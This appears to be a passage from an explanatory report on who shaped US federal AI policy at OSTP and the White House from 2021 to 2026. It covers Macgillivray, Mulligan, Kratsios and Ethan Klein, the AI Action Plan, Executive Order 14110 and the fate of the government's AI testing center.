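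Parker stayed until August 2022. Under Biden she also co-chaired a task force on a national research resource, a plan to give university researchers the computing power and data that mostly large companies could afford. She then went back to Tennessee to lead the university's AI program. She returned to OSTP in 2025, when Trump took office again, as principal deputy director under Kratsios. By then she had worked on federal AI policy under three presidents. The research agenda was mainly what carried over with her, since Biden and Trump agreed far more about funding AI research than about regulating AI.

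## Biden's principal deputies and Ethan Klein, 2021 to 2026

With the CTO post empty under Biden, two principal deputies led technology policy at OSTP: Alexander Macgillivray from 2021 to 2023, and then Deirdre Mulligan until January 2025.

### Macgillivray and Mulligan

Both were trained as lawyers. Macgillivray had worked at Google and been general counsel of Twitter before he became a deputy CTO under Obama. Mulligan was a professor at Berkeley's School of Information and a privacy expert. In May 2023 Mulligan, still deputy CTO for policy, and Jenny Yang of the Domestic Policy Council asked the public how employers used software to monitor and manage workers.

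Mulligan was principal deputy by 2 October 2023, when a staff list from OSTP (2023) gave her that title. The list has about 135 names, including interns, fellows and consultants. Three people on it were deputy CTOs: Austin Bonner for policy, Denice Ross for "tech capacity", and Dominique Duval-Diop, who was also the US chief data scientist. Nik Marda was the Technology Division's chief of staff. Most other entries give a subject but no division, so the list does not show how many people worked for Mulligan.

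Several other people at OSTP handled AI. Ben Buchanan was assistant director for cybersecurity and AI. Wade Shen ran the National AI Initiative Office and was also senior adviser to Arati Prabhakar, the OSTP director, which suggests he reported to her rather than to Mulligan. Alan Mislove covered "data and democracy", and a separate Science and Society division had its own deputy director, Danny Goroff. Kratsios had held the CTO title and led OSTP's AI work, but Mulligan's title did not put her in charge of AI.

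Some of the technology team's work had little to do with AI. In September 2022 OSTP published a technical report on how the government might build a digital dollar, and Macgillivray and Marda presented it in a White House blog post. The report compared designs but did not recommend issuing one. Trump stopped such work on 23 January 2025, when he barred agencies from establishing or promoting a digital dollar.

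### Where Biden's AI policies came from

Biden's main AI policies came from several parts of the White House, and the technology team led none of the five best known.

| Policy | Date | Who led it | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | October 2022 | OSTP's Science and Society division | Abandoned |
| Plan for a National AI Research Resource | January 2023 | A task force under OSTP and NSF | Trump's AI Action Plan supported it |
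| National AI research plan | May 2023 | The Select Committee on AI | OSTP began work on a new plan |
| Company commitments | July 2023 | The White House chief of staff's office | Trump arranged a new voluntary pact in September 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | The deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed | Revoked on 20 January |

The Blueprint was largely the work of Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the Science and Society division. Macgillivray's team was at most a contributor. Nelson and Eric Lander, Biden's first OSTP director, had called for a bill of rights for an automated world in October 2021. Lander resigned in February 2022, and Nelson ran OSTP until Prabhakar took over that October, the month the Blueprint came out. It set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation,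 and the option of dealing with a human instead.

The Blueprint had no legal force, so Trump had nothing to repeal. In March 2024, OMB issued a memorandum that made similar ideas binding on agencies. They had to test any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and stop using systems that fell short. Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept a shorter set of safeguards for what it called "high-impact" AI.

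Congress had ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource before Biden took office. The task force, which Lynne Parker had co-chaired, proposed in its final report spending $2.6 billion over six years on computing power, data and software for researchers. Congress did not provide that sum, but NSF started a smaller pilot in January 2024, with computing time and other help from agencies and companies.

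The proposal survived the change of president better than anything else in the table. Trump's AI Action Plan recommended a permanent operation to build on the pilot. The House Science Committee (2026) noted in its briefing for a hearing on the plan that a House task force led by a Republican and a Democrat had also called for wider access to computing power.

The May 2023 AI research plan kept the eight strategies from the 2019 plan and added one on working with other countries. The interagency committees that OSTP runs produced it, and the National AI Initiative Office was more closely involved than the principal deputy CTO. In April 2025, OSTP asked the public what a new plan should contain.

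OSTP had less control over the company commitments. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have insiders and outside experts test their models before release. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. The chief of staff's office ran the effort because securing promises from seven chief executives required the authority of the president's own staff. Buchanan, who soon became the White House special adviser on AI, connected OSTP to the people in charge.

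Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, and it gave dozens of other tasks to agencies. Reed chaired the White House AI Council that oversaw the work, and the OSTP director was one member among many. Two of OSTP's own tasks show how far the order spread across the office:

- OSTP and OMB had to identify where the government most needed AI specialists. This was close to the "tech capacity" work in Mulligan's team.
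- OSTP had to write rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that nobody could easily buy the genes of a dangerous virus. Biosecurity was a separate portfolio at OSTP. The rules came out in April 2024, and in May 2025 Trump told OSTP to revise or replace them.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. The new order required officials to review what agencies had done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes it a little more broadly, as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. The government's AI testing center, which the Commerce Department had set up days after Biden's order, passed the review and continued under a new name.

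### Kratsios as director and the AI Action Plan

Kratsios returned to OSTP as its director after four years at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March 2025, about two months into Trump's second term. McKenzie (2025) pointed out in *Trump Sends More Science and Tech Nominations to Senate* that Trump was filling science posts much faster than in his first term.

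Executive Order 14179 had given three officials 180 days to write a national plan for AI: Kratsios, the national security adviser, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto "czar". The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its three parts covered innovation, including the removal of regulations; data centers and the power they need; and getting other countries to use American AI. In May 2026, in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, Kratsios defined winning the AI race as "adoption, adoption, adoption".

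OSTP deserves much of the credit for the AI Action Plan but not all of it. Ethan Klein told senators that OSTP under Kratsios had written it. The host who introduced Kratsios in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* began to call him "the key force" behind it but rightly corrected this to "one of the key forces". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, also credited Krishnan with shaping the plan. Krishnan's post was formally at OSTP, but he worked closely with Sacks.

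In spring 2026 the administration sent Congress a proposal for a national AI law. Kratsios said it would replace differing state laws, which he thought large companies could cope with more easily than startups. It would also make companies give parents tools to control what their children see. He wanted existing regulators to handle most uses of AI, so the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would oversee medical devices that used it. But he also wanted the government to be able to test new models for biological and nuclear dangers and hacking ability, which was a larger role for government than he had proposed in 2018.

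### Klein's appointment and record

Trump nominated Klein in March 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee held his hearing on 17 September and approved him in November. The full Senate confirmed him as CTO on 18 December, almost five months after the AI Action Plan came out.

Klein had been an OSTP adviser for nearly all of Trump's first term, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Ethan Klein to be fifth US CTO*. He worked on AI, drones and agricultural biotechnology. He then earned a doctorate in nuclear science and engineering at MIT and a business degree at Stanford, and advised technology companies on working with government. In his testimony, *Statement of Dr. Ethan A. Klein* (2025), he said OSTP should not only coordinate research but also connect it with manufacturing, infrastructure, supply chains and worker training. He also thought debate about governing new technology had at times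 "leaned too far toward restraint".

**AI exports.** In a February 2026 speech, Klein called for the United States to supply its allies with American AI "across the full stack", from chips to finished applications. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the speech was one of his first since confirmation. He was promoting a program that Trump had ordered in July 2025 and assigned to the Commerce Department. Companies would propose packages of equipment and software, and the government would support those it chose with loans, investment and faster export licences. Kratsios was due to announce the program's progress at a summit in India later that month.

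Klein used his own field, nuclear energy, to support the case for exports. He argued that the United States had lost its lead in nuclear power because of heavy regulation, and that partner countries had turned to China and Russia. Other causes also played a part. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned many Americans against nuclear power, and builders repeatedly ran over budget. The comparison therefore also suggests that a serious AI accident could harm the industry more than careful rules would. Trump issued his main orders on nuclear energy in May 2025, and Klein credited OSTP under Kratsios with assisting on them.

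In May 2026, Route Fifty's *US tech official calls for 'transformational' use of AI in scientific discovery* reported Klein's prediction that AI agents would change the kinds of experiments scientists could do. He has promoted the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy that applies AI to science. Trump launched it in November 2025, again before Klein's confirmation. GovCIO's *White House CTO Outlines Federal AI Agenda* reported two of Klein's goals for the mission: to have a first set of automated research workflows within a year and, later, to double researchers' productivity. Other decisions by Trump could work against those goals. In April 2026, he dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees NSF, when the agency also had no permanent director.

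The Technology Modernization Fund's official biography of Ethan Klein lists quantum technology among his subjects, along with AI, nuclear energy and biotechnology. His best-known remarks as CTO have been about AI, and it is hard to connect any particular quantum policy with him.

Most of Klein's public record is therefore advocacy for programs that others started or run. That record may understate his work, much of which the public never sees.

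### Sacks, Wiles and Clayton

Trump also gave responsibility for AI policy to people outside OSTP's technology division, and changed them often. He named Sacks AI and crypto czar on 5 December 2024, before his inauguration (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks left the post early in 2026 and became co-chair of the president's panel of outside science advisers. Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June.

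By then the administration's more urgent problem was how to protect banks, power companies and the government after Anthropic developed Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence passing to a group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It did not profile Kratsios or Klein.

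Kratsios still had formal duties. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, compared two presidential directives of June 2026 in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Agencies had to consult Kratsios on a secret test of how well AI models could hack. He and OMB were also jointly responsible for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power. But the cyber director's office reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order, and the head of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to need special treatment.

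Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, never had the title of AI czar, and accounts differ on how much of AI policy she controlled. Axios wrote in June that she was not usually involved day to day. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published after she left, called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. Both descriptions could be right, because Wiles could settle disputes between departments without working on the details.

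On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for the technology. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, added Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Neither listed Kratsios or Klein as a member. According to Government Executive's *White House* page, the group had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton's role was broad for an intelligence chief, covering domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

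The task force was to report to Trump and Wiles, but Wiles left a month later. Stephen Miller, who had been deputy chief of staff, replaced her on 9 November, according to *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (Whisnant, 2026). Cairncross left too, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting national cyber director. The Senate had confirmed her to the Pentagon job in the same vote as Klein. In December 2026 Kratsios was still OSTP director, Klein was CTO and Clayton was AI czar.

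### The AI testing center

OSTP may have gained a more direct role in testing AI models. The Commerce Department's testing center, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), checks advanced models for safety and capabilities. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

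In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to "an office of the White House", but did not say which one. The October report suggests it was OSTP or the cyber director's office. OSTP now seems more likely, because Cairncross has left and Kratsios remains, but the White House has not confirmed it.

Critics feared that political staff could soften or suppress the center's findings, while others hoped the White House would bring it more attention and money. Before the October move, the center was already operating on $10 million a year without a permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its test results by August. The new arrangement did not cause those problems, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the White House is influencing the results unless the center resumes publishing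 them.
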